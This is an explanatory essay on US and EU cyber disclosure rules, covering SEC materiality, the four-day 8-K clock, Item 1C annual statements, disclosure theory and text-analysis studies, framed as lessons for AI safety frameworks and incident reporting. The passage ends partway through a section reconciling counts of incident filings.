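# What mandatory cyber disclosure rules teach about requiring companies to disclose AI risks

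## The cyber disclosure rules and what they were meant to achieve

Cyber disclosure rules are laws that require organisations to tell outsiders about attacks on their computer systems or how they guard against them. The first modern one, a California statute that took effect in July 2003, requires businesses to tell residents when their unencrypted personal data reaches an unauthorised person. Every other US state has since passed a breach notification law, the last being Alabama and South Dakota in 2018. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, issued advice on cyber disclosure in 2011 and adopted a binding rule in July 2023. US and EU legislators have also set up confidential reporting, in which companies report attacks to a government agency, usually without the public finding out.

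Lawmakers have begun to place similar duties on companies that build artificial intelligence. Laws in California (from January 2026) and New York (from January 2027) require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework describes which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It is roughly equivalent to a listed company's annual description of its cyber defences, and an AI incident report is roughly equivalent to a breach report. Some of the cyber duties go back two decades, so researchers have had time to check what companies wrote and what changed as a result.

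### People, investors and agencies

Breach notification laws are meant to help people whose data has leaked. Someone who learns that a thief has their Social Security number can freeze their credit file or watch their bank account. Legislators also hoped that the expense and embarrassment of notifying customers would push companies to protect data better. State laws differ in what counts as personal data, how long a company has to notify people, and whether it can skip notification if it judges harm unlikely. Congress has never passed a general federal breach notification law, but a federal rule for health records requires notice no later than 60 calendar days after a breach is discovered.

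Disclosure to investors has another purpose. In the release that adopted its 2023 rule, the SEC (2023) said that notice to patients under the health rule covers what a breach means for them, while a securities filing covers what it means for the company. A breach can therefore seriously harm a hundred thousand patients without the company having to tell shareholders. But the SEC added that harm to customers can make a data theft important to investors even when the direct costs are small, so the two kinds of disclosure are less separate than they first appear.

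Reports to agencies are meant to help governments respond. The main US law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which covers sectors such as energy, water and hospitals. Companies will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can link reports from different victims and warn the next target. CISA may share the reports with other federal agencies but may publish them only in anonymised form. US bank regulators run a quicker and simpler scheme for banks, and the European Union's NIS2 directive requires essential and important businesses across most of the economy to report in stages.

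| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach notification laws | Affected residents, often also the state's attorney general | Varies by state | In force in all 50 states |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Investors and the public | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | In force since December 2023 |
| SEC Form 10-K, Item 1C | Investors and the public | Once a year | In force for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2023 |
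| CIRCIA | CISA, in confidence | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Not yet in force |
| US bank regulators' notification rule | The bank's federal regulator | 36 hours after the bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | In force since 2022 |
| EU NIS2 directive | A national authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month of that notice | In force; national laws were due by October 2024 and many countries missed the date |

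CIRCIA has been the slowest to progress. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 legal deadline for a final one. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and everyone else reports voluntarily. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the text is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far CISA has trimmed the list of companies and incidents it covers. A confidential national reporting scheme is one of the more obvious models for AI incidents, but the American one has no record to study.

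### From guidance to a binding rule

The SEC spent twelve years trying to get cyber disclosure without a dedicated rule. In 2011 its staff said that no existing requirement mentioned cyber risk, but that several general ones might cover it, including the duties to describe risk factors, legal proceedings and anything else needed to keep a report from misleading its readers. In 2018 the commissioners repeated this in their own guidance. They also urged companies to have proper procedures for deciding what to disclose, and reminded insiders not to trade on news of a breach before it was public.

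The results disappointed the SEC. Its staff found that companies differed widely in how much they revealed about the cause, scope and effect of incidents, and that some disclosed cyber risks alongside unrelated matters, where investors would struggle to find them. The agency cited evidence that companies were under-reporting attacks. It also worried about the time between a breach and its announcement, when shares are mispriced and employees or the attackers can profit by trading on what they know. It concluded that companies would not make uniform, comparable disclosures unless a rule required them to.

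Some companies had complained that a detailed list of topics would push them to design their security around the list. The SEC answered that it meant to inform investors, "not to influence whether and how companies manage their cybersecurity risk". By that standard, the rule succeeds if investors learn something useful, even if no network becomes safer. Breach notification laws were also meant to improve security, but it would be unfair to judge the SEC rule by a goal the agency disclaimed. However, many people who cite the rule as a model for AI hope that disclosure will also make AI safer.

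### What counts as material

The 2023 rule relies on materiality, the test that triggers most US securities disclosure. The definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about what shareholders should have been told before a vote. A fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder making the decision at hand or, in the Court's other phrasing, to significantly change the "total mix" of information available to that shareholder.

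That works well enough for things that have happened. For things that might happen, the Court added a second step in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), where a company had repeatedly and falsely denied holding merger talks. The Court held that whether the talks were material depended on weighing the probability of the merger against its importance to the company. Suppose a company worth $10 billion finds that intruders reached the server that holds its product designs. It estimates a 5% chance that they copied the designs, which would cost it $3 billion. Five per cent of $3 billion is $150 million, or 1.5% of the company's value, which makes the intrusion a serious candidate for disclosure. A computer failure at a regional office that is certain to cost $2 million is not. This multiplication shows roughly how an unlikely event can matter more than a certain one, though the Court did not prescribe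 it.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about scattered reports that a cold remedy had destroyed patients' sense of smell, the Supreme Court refused to reduce the materiality test to a statistical cut-off. In 2023, some commenters asked the SEC for a numerical trigger, such as losses above a set share of revenue. The SEC also declined, because damage to a company's reputation may be material long before anyone can quantify it, and it reminded companies to resolve doubts in favour of investors.

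The drawback of this flexibility is that the company has to make the judgement itself, usually when its security team is under severe strain and it knows neither the probability nor the magnitude with any confidence. Two honest companies with the same facts could reach different conclusions.

### The four-day clock

Listed companies report major events on Form 8-K, with material cyber incidents under Item 1.05. The rule does not require disclosure within four days of a hack, although people often describe it that way.

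The process starts with an incident, which the SEC defined broadly as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or data. This includes systems the company uses but does not own, so a breach at a cloud provider can require its customer to file. After discovering an incident, the company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to file. For example, a company that discovers an intrusion on Monday 2 March 2026 and concludes on Monday 16 March that it is material has until Friday 20 March to file.

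Since the clock starts with a decision, a company could try to delay it by putting off the decision. The SEC gave examples of what it would treat as unreasonable delay, including a board committee postponing its meeting beyond the usual time and a company rewriting its response procedures to lengthen its own assessment deadlines. A company also cannot wait for a complete investigation if it already knows that someone has taken large amounts of its most important data. These examples cover deliberate stalling but do little about a company that investigates at an ordinary, unhurried pace, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the two apart.

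The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company, including its finances. The original proposal would also have made companies state whether the incident was still going on, whether they had fixed it and whether data had been stolen or altered. Commenters objected that such details would help the attackers, and the SEC dropped all three. The final rule also exempts technical information that would hamper a company's response. If a company does not yet have some of the required information, it must say so in the filing and file an amendment within four business days of finding out.

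The SEC insisted that companies "file" the report instead of "furnishing" it, which exposes them to more liability for false statements. But a company that files late does not lose access to the short form for selling new securities, and it has limited protection from fraud claims for failing to file on time.

Only the US Attorney General can authorise a delay on security grounds, by determining that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and telling the SEC so in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days and be extended by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, it can be extended by a final period of up to 60 days, for national security only, for a total of up to 120 days. Any further delay requires a special order from the SEC. An ordinary police investigation is not grounds for a delay, although many commenters had asked that it should be.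 Phone companies also have a minor exception, because a telecommunications rule bars them from announcing some breaches for seven business days after they notify the Secret Service and the FBI.

### The annual statement, and AT&T's three texts

The other half of the rule concerns the annual report, Form 10-K, which now has a section called Item 1C. Its contents come from Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of company reports outside the financial statements. A company must describe:

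- its processes, if any, for assessing, identifying and managing material cyber risks, including whether they form part of its general risk management, whether it uses outside assessors or consultants, and whether it checks risks from its suppliers;
- whether cyber risks, including those from past incidents, have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to;
- how the board oversees cyber risk, which committee does the work, and how that committee gets its information;
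- management's role, including who is responsible and what expertise they have.

Here too, the final version requires less than the draft. Companies mostly have to describe who reports to whom. The SEC removed items on how companies detect attacks, how they plan to recover and what they changed after earlier incidents. It dropped a proposal that companies name directors with cyber expertise. It also rejected requests that companies report numerical measures, disclose independent audits and state whether they follow the widely used National Institute of Standards and Technology framework. Those would have been among the easiest facts for investors to compare across companies.

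*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) sets side by side three passages from the telephone company AT&T's 2024 filings, which illustrate how the disclosure requirements fit together. In the general risk factors of Item 1A, AT&T's February annual report warned that cyberattacks "may have a material adverse effect on our operations", and listed the usual kinds, such as viruses, ransomware and stolen credentials. Item 1C of the same report explained that the board had delegated oversight of data security to its audit committee, and that a Chief Security Office led a "large team of highly trained security professionals across multiple countries". On 12 July, AT&T filed a Form 8-K under Item 1.05, which said it had learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. AT&T now believed that attackers had entered its workspace on another company's cloud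 platform and, between 14 and 25 April, had taken records of customers' calls and texts.

Twelve weeks passed between 19 April and 12 July. AT&T explained in the filing that the Justice Department had approved a delay in May and again in June, so the case is also an example of the Attorney General's exception being used.

The risk factor is boilerplate, since it would be true of nearly any company with a network. The Form 8-K gives dates, a place and a description of what went missing. Item 1C is more specific than the risk factor but less so than the 8-K. A reader could check that the audit committee oversees cybersecurity, but could not easily check a phrase like "highly trained". No description of committees in February could have predicted what happened in April, so a fairer test is whether an investor who read a hundred such sections could tell the well-defended companies from the others.

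### The review of 2026

Both cyber items remain in force as of early December 2026, but their future is uncertain. In January, SEC chair Paul Atkins announced a review of all of Regulation S-K in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, arguing that the rules elicit too much information that no reasonable investor would care about. In April, five financial trade associations, including the American Bankers Association, responded with a joint letter asking the SEC to rescind Items 106 and 1.05, or failing that to narrow them and protect companies that make forward-looking statements about cyber risk, according to a summary by freewritings.law (2026). In the letter itself, published by the securities industry association SIFMA (2026), they also request the same relief for foreign companies with US listings, which have parallel duties on other forms.

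By July more than a hundred letters had arrived. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026) discussed a "materiality overlay" suggested by several of the letter writers, which would let a company leave out anything Regulation S-K requires if the information is not material to that company. He thought this might be helpful. He tied materiality firmly to financial returns and did not mention the cyber rule.

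A materiality overlay would have little effect on Item 1.05, which is part of Form 8-K and already applies only to material incidents. It would affect Item 1C more. Companies must currently describe the board's oversight of cyber risk whether or not the information is material. Under an overlay, a company could omit that description if it considered its committee structure unimportant to investors. Filings would be shorter, but a missing description could reflect either weak oversight or just a lawyer's view of what investors care about.

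The first formal proposal from the wider effort, issued on 13 November 2026, covers executive and director pay. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes it as potentially the most comprehensive revision of the pay disclosure rules since 2006. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would not amend Item 106 of Regulation S-K. The SEC had planned a separate, larger proposal for the autumn, but Ho (2026), in *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*, reported in late summer that no draft had reached the White House and expected the proposal to come later. Nothing that would change the cyber items has appeared since.

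### Whether silence gives a company away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an economic argument that rules like these should be unnecessary. If companies can prove what they say at no cost, and investors know that the companies have the information, good companies will disclose it and investors will treat silence as bad news.

In a simple example, five companies differ only in how well they protect their systems. With full information, their shares would be worth $60, $70, $80, $90 and $100. Investors know these values but not which company is which, so if nobody discloses, every share trades at the average, $80. The $100 and $90 companies can therefore raise their share prices by proving their quality. Once they do, investors know that the remaining companies are worth $60, $70 or $80, and price them at $70. The $80 company now gains by disclosing, which lowers the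 price of the last two to $65, so the $70 company discloses too. Only the $60 company stays silent, and investors value it at $60, so they learn what every company is worth without a law requiring disclosure.

Most of the argument's assumptions fail for cyber risk. One is that disclosure costs nothing, an assumption Robert Verrecchia dropped in 1983. Suppose that proving its quality costs a company $12 a share in audits, legal advice and management time. The $100 company still nets $88 by disclosing, and the $90 company nets $78, both more than they would get by staying silent. The $80 company would net only $68 by disclosing, compared with $70 by staying silent. It therefore stays silent, as do the two companies below it, and investors cannot tell it from those weaker companies.

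Ignorance similarly weakens voluntary disclosure, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each value, and only one of each pair knows how good its own defences are. The five ignorant companies have nothing to disclose. If the informed companies worth $60 and $70 also stay silent, the silent group has seven members with an average value of about $75.70. The informed $80 company prefers to disclose, but the informed $70 company gains by staying silent among companies that do not know their own value. This matters for cyber risk because intruders can sit in a network for months before anyone notices. It also gives companies a reason not to test their defences, since a company that never tests has no findings to disclose and investors cannot distinguish it from one that tested and found weaknesses.

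Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out that companies usually worry about revealing too much to competitors, but with cyber disclosure the worry is that criminals might use the text to plan a break-in. In the example of the five companies, if a description detailed enough to convince investors raised expected losses from attacks by $25 a share, even the $100 company would net only $75 by disclosing, less than the $80 it gets by saying nothing. No company would then disclose, so investors would learn nothing from silence. Companies with weak security have another reason for caution, since a commenter warned the SEC that attackers may target firms whose security looks unsophisticated. Investors therefore can't reliably tell whether a vague disclosure came from a careful company or a careless one.

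The SEC still relied on investors to interpret silence. Some commenters wanted the agency to make companies without any cyber policies say so, and one argued that "investors should not be left to intuit the meaning of a company's silence". The SEC declined, reasoning that if a company reports a material cyber risk but describes no process for managing it, investors can draw the conclusion for themselves. That works only if companies with little to describe say nothing, and they could instead write a few lines about outside consultants and regular reviews.

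Mandatory disclosure rules can make silent companies report, but they can't by themselves make the reports informative. If a company worth $60 and a company worth $100 can both comply by publishing the same paragraph, investors can't tell them apart and go back to valuing each at $80, minus its legal costs.

### Three predictions

Haapamäki and Sihvonen draw on this body of theory for three accounts of what a mandatory annual statement might do.

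Disclosure may inform investors. If it does, companies with different cyber defences should publish noticeably different statements, and share prices or trading should respond when the statements come out, at least for companies whose statements surprise the market.

Mandatory disclosure may instead produce safe standard wording. Companies would satisfy their lawyers, copy their peers and reveal nothing that attackers or plaintiffs could use. The disclosures should then look alike, and any remaining differences should depend more on a company's size or choice of advisers than on its exposure to cyber risk. Share prices should not react, because the disclosures would contain no new information.

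The remaining possibility is that annual reports only confirm what investors already know. Frank Gigler and Thomas Hemmer argued in 1998 that where companies release important news quickly, the later mandatory report brings few surprises. The report is still valuable because managers are less likely to exaggerate in the quick announcements if they know it will expose them. Prices would not react to the annual report in this case either, but the system would be working, because they would have reacted earlier, on the day of the Form 8-K.

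The idea that annual reports confirm earlier news fits earnings better than Item 1C. Companies announce earnings before the annual report repeats them, but very few announce in advance which committee hears about cyber risk or what qualifications the head of security has. A first Item 1C statement therefore had little earlier news to confirm, apart from incidents already reported. Still, a flat share price on the day of the annual report is consistent with both confirmation and empty wording, so telling them apart requires examining the statements' wording as well as price data.

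## Annual cyber risk statements: what text analysis found

Thousands of companies file cyber statements every year, so researchers mostly use software to judge the wording. They can measure a statement's length, how much of it is padding, how detailed it is, and how much its subject matter differs from another text's. These measures don't show whether a statement is true or helps anyone, so researchers also need outside evidence, such as whether the companies that described the most risk went on to suffer the most breaches.

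### How to measure a text

The crudest measure is the number of words. Companies with more to explain usually write more, but so do companies with cautious lawyers. Haapamäki and Sihvonen therefore used two more measures in their study of the first Item 1C statements.

The first is redundancy, which they call bloat. They had a language model summarise each statement and calculated how much shorter the summary was. A 291-word summary of a 710-word statement is 59% shorter, so the statement's bloat score is 0.59. The score depends on what the model keeps in the summary.

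To measure specificity, they used software that recognises names, dates, quantities and similar details, and divided the number of details by the number of words. "We regularly review our safeguards" scores zero, while "Our security chief has briefed the board every quarter since 2021" scores higher. But the software counts every detail equally, so a company that names a well-known security standard gets credit for it even if most of its competitors follow the same standard.

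To compare what two texts are about, researchers sort the sentences into topics and work out each topic's share of each text. They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a topic's share of the new text, qᵢ is its share of the old text, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the old text was half about threats and half about defences, while the new one is 10% about threats and 90% about defences. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. If the shares are identical, the divergence is zero. It rises quickly when a topic takes up much of the new text but very little of the old, and it is infinite if the new text covers a topic that the old text didn't.

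### The voluntary years

*The Influence of Pressure on Cybersecurity Disclosures* found that companies were already disclosing more about cybersecurity before the SEC staff's 2011 guidance, and that disclosure increased substantially afterwards. By about 2018, over 90% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, listed cyber risk among their risk factors, according to Audit Analytics' *Nearly 70% of affected public companies did not report cybersecurity breaches*. Yet Audit Analytics counted 84 breaches at SEC-registered companies in 2017, of which only 29 appeared in SEC filings.

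Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, tested whether cyber risk warnings predicted later incidents. Before the SEC's 2011 guidance, companies that disclosed cyber risk were more likely than others to report an incident later. After the guidance, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. In their view, the SEC may have unintentionally encouraged companies to disclose cyber risk whatever their actual level of risk.

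This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are high-risk, with a 20% chance of a breach in the coming year, and the other 900 are low-risk, with a 2% chance. At first, 60 of the high-risk companies and 40 of the low-risk ones disclose cyber risk. The expected breach rate is 12.8% among companies that disclose and 2.8% among those that don't, so a disclosure is a useful warning. Then the regulator issues guidance, and 95% of each group disclose. The expected breach rate is now 3.8% whether or not a company discloses. Every disclosure is accurate, since even the low-risk companies face some risk, but an investor can no longer learn anything from whether a company made one.

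Part of the weakening may be statistical, because once nearly every company discloses, too few nondisclosing companies remain for comparison, and even a real difference becomes hard to detect. Li and colleagues still found that the length of the risk factors was related to later incidents, and they concluded that their results broadly supported the SEC's emphasis on cyber disclosure.

Florackis and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They scored companies' risk factors from 2007 to 2018 by their similarity to those of companies that had suffered a major attack (Adams and Moore, *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, 2025). Their measure predicted future attacks (*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, 2024). So whether a company included a cyber risk factor became a poor guide to its risk, but what it wrote there,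 and how much, remained somewhat informative.

Investors had to work harder to extract that information, though. *Public companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures* (Gao, Calderon and Tang, 2020) followed 112 companies from 2007 to 2018 and found that their cyber disclosures grew steadily longer. They also became harder to read and used more legal language. Longer disclosures coincided with both rounds of SEC guidance and with a company's own past breaches. Investors also had many other risks to read about. S&P 500 companies reported an average of almost 32 risk factors each, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023).

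Companies have a legal reason to write long, standardised risk factors. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) found that courts and regulators were less likely to fault them. Making the text shorter and more specific may please investors but leave the company more exposed in court.

### What ransomware victims had told investors

Adams and Moore, of the University of Tulsa, studied 61 US listed companies that suffered a ransomware attack between 2018 and 2021, and so had certainly faced a serious cyber risk. In such an attack, criminals typically scramble a victim's files and demand payment. Adams and Moore sorted 7,681 cyber statements from the companies' annual reports by hand, according to whether each described a possible risk, actual damage, the response to an incident or a measure to reduce future risk.

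Before the attack, 94% of the companies had warned that a cyber incident could disrupt their business, but only 18% had mentioned ransomware. Afterwards, 59% listed it as a risk. Some of the early omissions are understandable, because ransomware grew rapidly during those years and a lawyer drafting a report in 2018 might not have singled it out. But a third of the companies didn't mention ransomware as a risk before the attack or as a cause of damage afterwards, which is harder to excuse.

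Some companies barely changed their wording. The clothing company Guess told investors each year from 2018 to 2020 that it was investing in "computer hardware, network infrastructure, system applications and cyber security". Over the next three years it dropped an introductory clause, added a reference to new technologies, and inserted a comma and a hyphen. Steelcase, a furniture maker, had published nothing about cybersecurity before its cyberattack. It later reported that the attack had delayed about $60 million of revenue, which it did not consider material.

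Nineteen of the 61 companies described their incidents as immaterial. Only 14 gave a figure for their losses, with a median of $17.9 million for incidents they called immaterial and $44.5 million for the rest. As a share of revenue, the medians were 0.49% and 0.81%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few companies only a very large difference would have been. Adams and Moore conclude that investors learn little from the word "immaterial".

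Their data also give an early look at what Item 1C changed. Without the new section, the median company's 2023 report contained 16 statements about what might go wrong and one about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. With it, the number of statements about reducing risk rose to 19, while the number about possible harm hardly changed. Adams and Moore left analysis of what the new statements said for later work. Because every company in their sample had been a victim, they also could not compare victims' earlier disclosures with those of non-victims.

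### The first Item 1C statements

Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied the larger sample, which covers statements from 3,440 companies that filed annual reports in 2024. The median statement was 710 words long, and the middle half ranged from 516 to 925 words. Bloat averaged 0.59, compared with 0.79 in earlier research on the section where managers discuss the company's results. The statements contained about five specific details per hundred words, similar to ordinary risk factors.

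Company size predicted the three measures better than industry did, with size group alone explaining 8% to 13% of the variation and industry explaining 1% to 6%. Companies worth more than $10 billion wrote about 900 words on average, and those worth less than $10 million wrote about 500. The larger companies' statements were more specific but also more padded. Financial companies and utilities wrote the most. Healthcare companies were in the low to middle range, even though they hold sensitive patient data.

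Companies also tended to write statements about as long and specific as those of their closest competitors. Companies with a board risk committee wrote longer and more specific statements. Companies audited by one of the four largest accounting firms wrote slightly more specific and slightly more bloated statements, but the evidence for both differences was weak. Companies whose previous annual report contained more legal language wrote shorter and less specific cyber statements, which Haapamäki and Sihvonen interpret as a defence against lawsuits.

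Past attacks and weak IT controls predicted none of the three measures. Companies that had previously disclosed an attack wrote about 1% more than otherwise similar companies that had not. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% less to 5% more, which is narrow enough to rule out a large difference in length. Companies whose managers' calls with analysts suggested greater exposure to cyber risk wrote more, but they were no more specific. Technology companies wrote about 11% more than otherwise similar companies and were also no more specific. However, the paper's summary lists technology status among the traits that made no difference.

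Under voluntary disclosure, a breach was one of the better predictors of how much a company would write. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that breached companies used to have a special reason to reassure investors, and that the rule removed the difference by making every company write. They also think companies still use their discretion to limit what they reveal. Their measures capture the form of a statement and not its meaning, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. A breached company and its competitor could describe quite different arrangements in the same number of words.

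Together, the traits explained only 16% to 18% of the variation between statements. Some of the rest may reflect real differences in how companies manage cyber risk, and some may just reflect who drafted the text.

### How new the text was

Most companies added text for Item 1C instead of moving paragraphs from their risk factors. The median company had 26 sentences about cybersecurity in its risk factors in 2024, up from 25 the year before, and another 29 in Item 1C.

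Those sentences also covered different topics. Haapamäki and Sihvonen trained a program to recognise eight topics, using the subheadings in companies' Item 1C statements as labels, and then applied it to the risk factors in Item 1A. The table gives the average share they found for each topic. The last column applies the KL formula to those averages, with Item 1C as the new text.

| Topic | Item 1A, 2024 | Item 1C, 2024 | Contribution to divergence |
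|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and their material effects | 76.1% | 13.3% | −0.23 |
| Processes for managing risk | 16.2% | 42.6% | 0.41 |
| Integration with general risk management | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.04 |
| Board oversight | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.62 |
| Management's role | 0.9% | 12.9% | 0.34 |
| Use of outside experts | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.05 |
| Oversight of suppliers | 5.3% | 5.0% | 0.00 |
| Escalation of incidents | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.04 |
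| Total | | | 1.27 |

Board oversight, for example, contributes 0.204 × ln(0.204/0.010), or 0.62. Treating Item 1A as the new text instead gives a total of 1.11. Comparing the 2023 and 2024 risk factors in the same way gives almost zero, so Item 1C added new material.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen report a much larger divergence of 5.92, which is the median of the values they calculated for each company. The figure of 1.27 comes from shares averaged across all companies, which hides the gaps in individual filings. If board oversight takes up 1% of the cyber sentences in risk factors, a company with 26 such sentences would have about a quarter of a sentence on it, so most companies probably had none. The formula would then divide by zero, which researchers usually avoid by replacing the zero with a very small number.

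The result depends heavily on which number replaces the zeros. Imagine a company whose risk factors have 20 sentences about threats, four about risk processes, two about suppliers and none on the other topics, and whose Item 1C has the average mix. Replacing each zero with one in 10,000 gives a divergence of about 3.0. For the same two texts, one in a million gives 4.8 and one in a billion gives 7.4. Haapamäki and Sihvonen don't explain how they handled zeros, so their method is only a likely explanation for the gap. Differences between companies' topic mixes could also account for some of it. A different logarithm base could not explain the gap, since the averages give only 1.83 even in base 2.

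Either way, the content was new, but 5.92 is a poor measure of how new it was. The topics also follow the SEC's list of requirements, so any company that wrote a few sentences on each one would score as having moved far from its old risk factors, even if it revealed little.

### Who benefits from the statements

Before their statistical work, Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed four practitioners and had each read a selection of Item 1C statements. The four were a research chief at a listed cybersecurity company, a board member at another, the leader of a cybersecurity industry association, and the finance chief of a listed company, who also sat on an audit committee.

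All four thought that companies wrote the statements mainly to comply with the rule. They blamed the vague wording on fear of lawsuits and of revealing sensitive information. They also worried about small companies, which face the same requirements with fewer staff. One warned that large companies' reports could give "an unrealistic view of the average company's actual cybersecurity level".

They did see value in the rule, but mostly inside companies. To describe who oversees cyber risk, a company has to document who does, and the board can then hold that person to account. This is plausible, and it would be a benefit even if no investor read the disclosure. But four people are a small sample, three of them work in or for the cybersecurity industry, and none represented investors. Text analysis can't confirm their view either, because a company that reorganised its oversight could publish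 the same paragraph as one that merely wrote down its existing arrangements.

### Have the statements converged, and do they help attackers?

The five financial trade associations that want the SEC to rescind Item 106 take a harsher view, arguing in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K (File No. CLL-15)* (April 2026) that there has been "notable convergence" in how companies describe their security frameworks, reporting lines, incident response and governance. They attribute this partly to companies copying their peers and partly to companies designing internal processes around the rule, but they give no figures for the convergence. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested simplifying Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*.

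Companies could easily have copied each other's statements. *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, by Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues for the law firm Gibson Dunn, analysed the first statements of 97 of the largest US companies, so anyone drafting a later statement could see what these companies had written. *Unpacking the first wave of Form 10-K cyber disclosures*, by the accounting firm PwC, went further and gave advice based on early filings. It lists details that companies should potentially leave out, including the names of their technology vendors and very specific security controls.

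Companies' statements resembled those of their closest competitors in length and specificity, which is consistent with the associations' account. But companies in the same business could also produce similar statements without copying if they face similar threats and hire the same law firms. A single year of data also can't show that statements have converged over time. In that first year, their lengths varied widely, from 68 to 1,697 words after excluding the shortest and longest 1%.

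Earlier evidence gives the associations some support. In *The Impact of the 2018 SEC Guidance*, Bohn and Schiereck studied security disclosures in the healthcare sector. After the guidance, overall similarity across their sample stayed the same, but disclosures from companies in the same industry segment became more alike. If Item 1C had a similar effect, a bank's statement would now look more like other banks' statements without looking more like a retailer's. Companies have now filed three rounds of Item 1C statements, so researchers could check this by comparing the wording of each year's statements. They would need to exclude phrases that the rule more or less dictates.

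The associations also complain that the statements help attackers. They argue that criminals can use the filings to identify the officers responsible for security, then impersonate them or send them fraudulent emails. Descriptions of how a company checks its suppliers might also reveal weaknesses. These worries are reasonable, but testing them would require comparing how often companies with more specific statements were later attacked with how often similar companies with vaguer ones were. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined only attacks that came before the statements. The SEC had also already removed the most detailed requirements from its draft, and companies that followed PwC's advice would have left out much of the information most useful to an attacker.

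The associations complain that the statements are too generic for investors and too revealing to criminals. Both could be true of a security chief's job title, which helps someone write a convincing fraudulent email but reveals almost nothing about the quality of the company's defences. However, the more alike the statements become, the less they can help an attacker choose between targets. The complaints are therefore strongest when applied to different parts of the text, and the SEC could deal with the problem of disclosing officers' details by narrowing one requirement without repealing the rest.

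### New content and useful content

Item 1C achieved more than the 2011 and 2018 guidance. It made companies write about matters that their risk factors had mostly ignored. Investors can now look up which committee oversees cyber risk at almost any listed company, and can challenge the company if the answer seems inadequate.

It is unclear whether the new text helps investors tell well-defended companies from the others. So far, the length and detail of a statement seem to depend more on the company's size than on its record of attacks or control failures, and Haapamäki and Sihvonen found little sign that share prices responded. Companies are also still reluctant to disclose what they spend on security. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* suggests that, without evidence of a benefit, they may think it safer not to.

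In the Tulsa study, one result suggests that companies' descriptions of their defences may be informative. Only four of the 14 ransomware victims that reported a monetary loss had described measures to reduce cyber risk before the attack, compared with 26 of the 47 that reported no monetary loss. Better-prepared companies might have lost less. But insured companies were also much more likely to report a figure, probably because making a claim forces a company to add up its losses, so the comparison may partly reflect which companies had calculated their losses.

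A better test would be to check whether the 2024 statements predicted breaches in 2025 and 2026, as Li and colleagues did with the older risk factors. Every company must now file a statement, so filing one can't predict anything. Researchers would have to check whether companies suffered fewer breaches if they made particular claims, such as that the security chief reports directly to the board or that the company assesses its suppliers.

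## Incident filings: how many, how fast, how specific and how enforced

Checking Item 1C statements against later breaches requires a list of breaches. The obvious source is Form 8-K filings, which since December 2023 should include every cyber incident that a listed company has judged material. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, counts only 26 companies that reported an incident under Item 1.05 by the end of 2024. For comparison, Haapamäki and Sihvonen's sample has 3,440 companies, and 26 is less than 1% of that number. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) describes this as far fewer filings than the growth in ransomware and other attacks would suggest.

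### Reconciling the counts

Other sources give totals as high as 309, mostly because they count different things. A single incident can produce several filings. A company might first announce the incident under Item 8.01, the part of Form 8-K for voluntary disclosures, file under Item 1.05 once it decides the incident is material, and amend that filing as it learns more. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, from the data vendor sec-api.io, gives the example of River Financial, which filed under Item 1.05 in 2026 and amended the filing three times, for a total of four filings on one incident.

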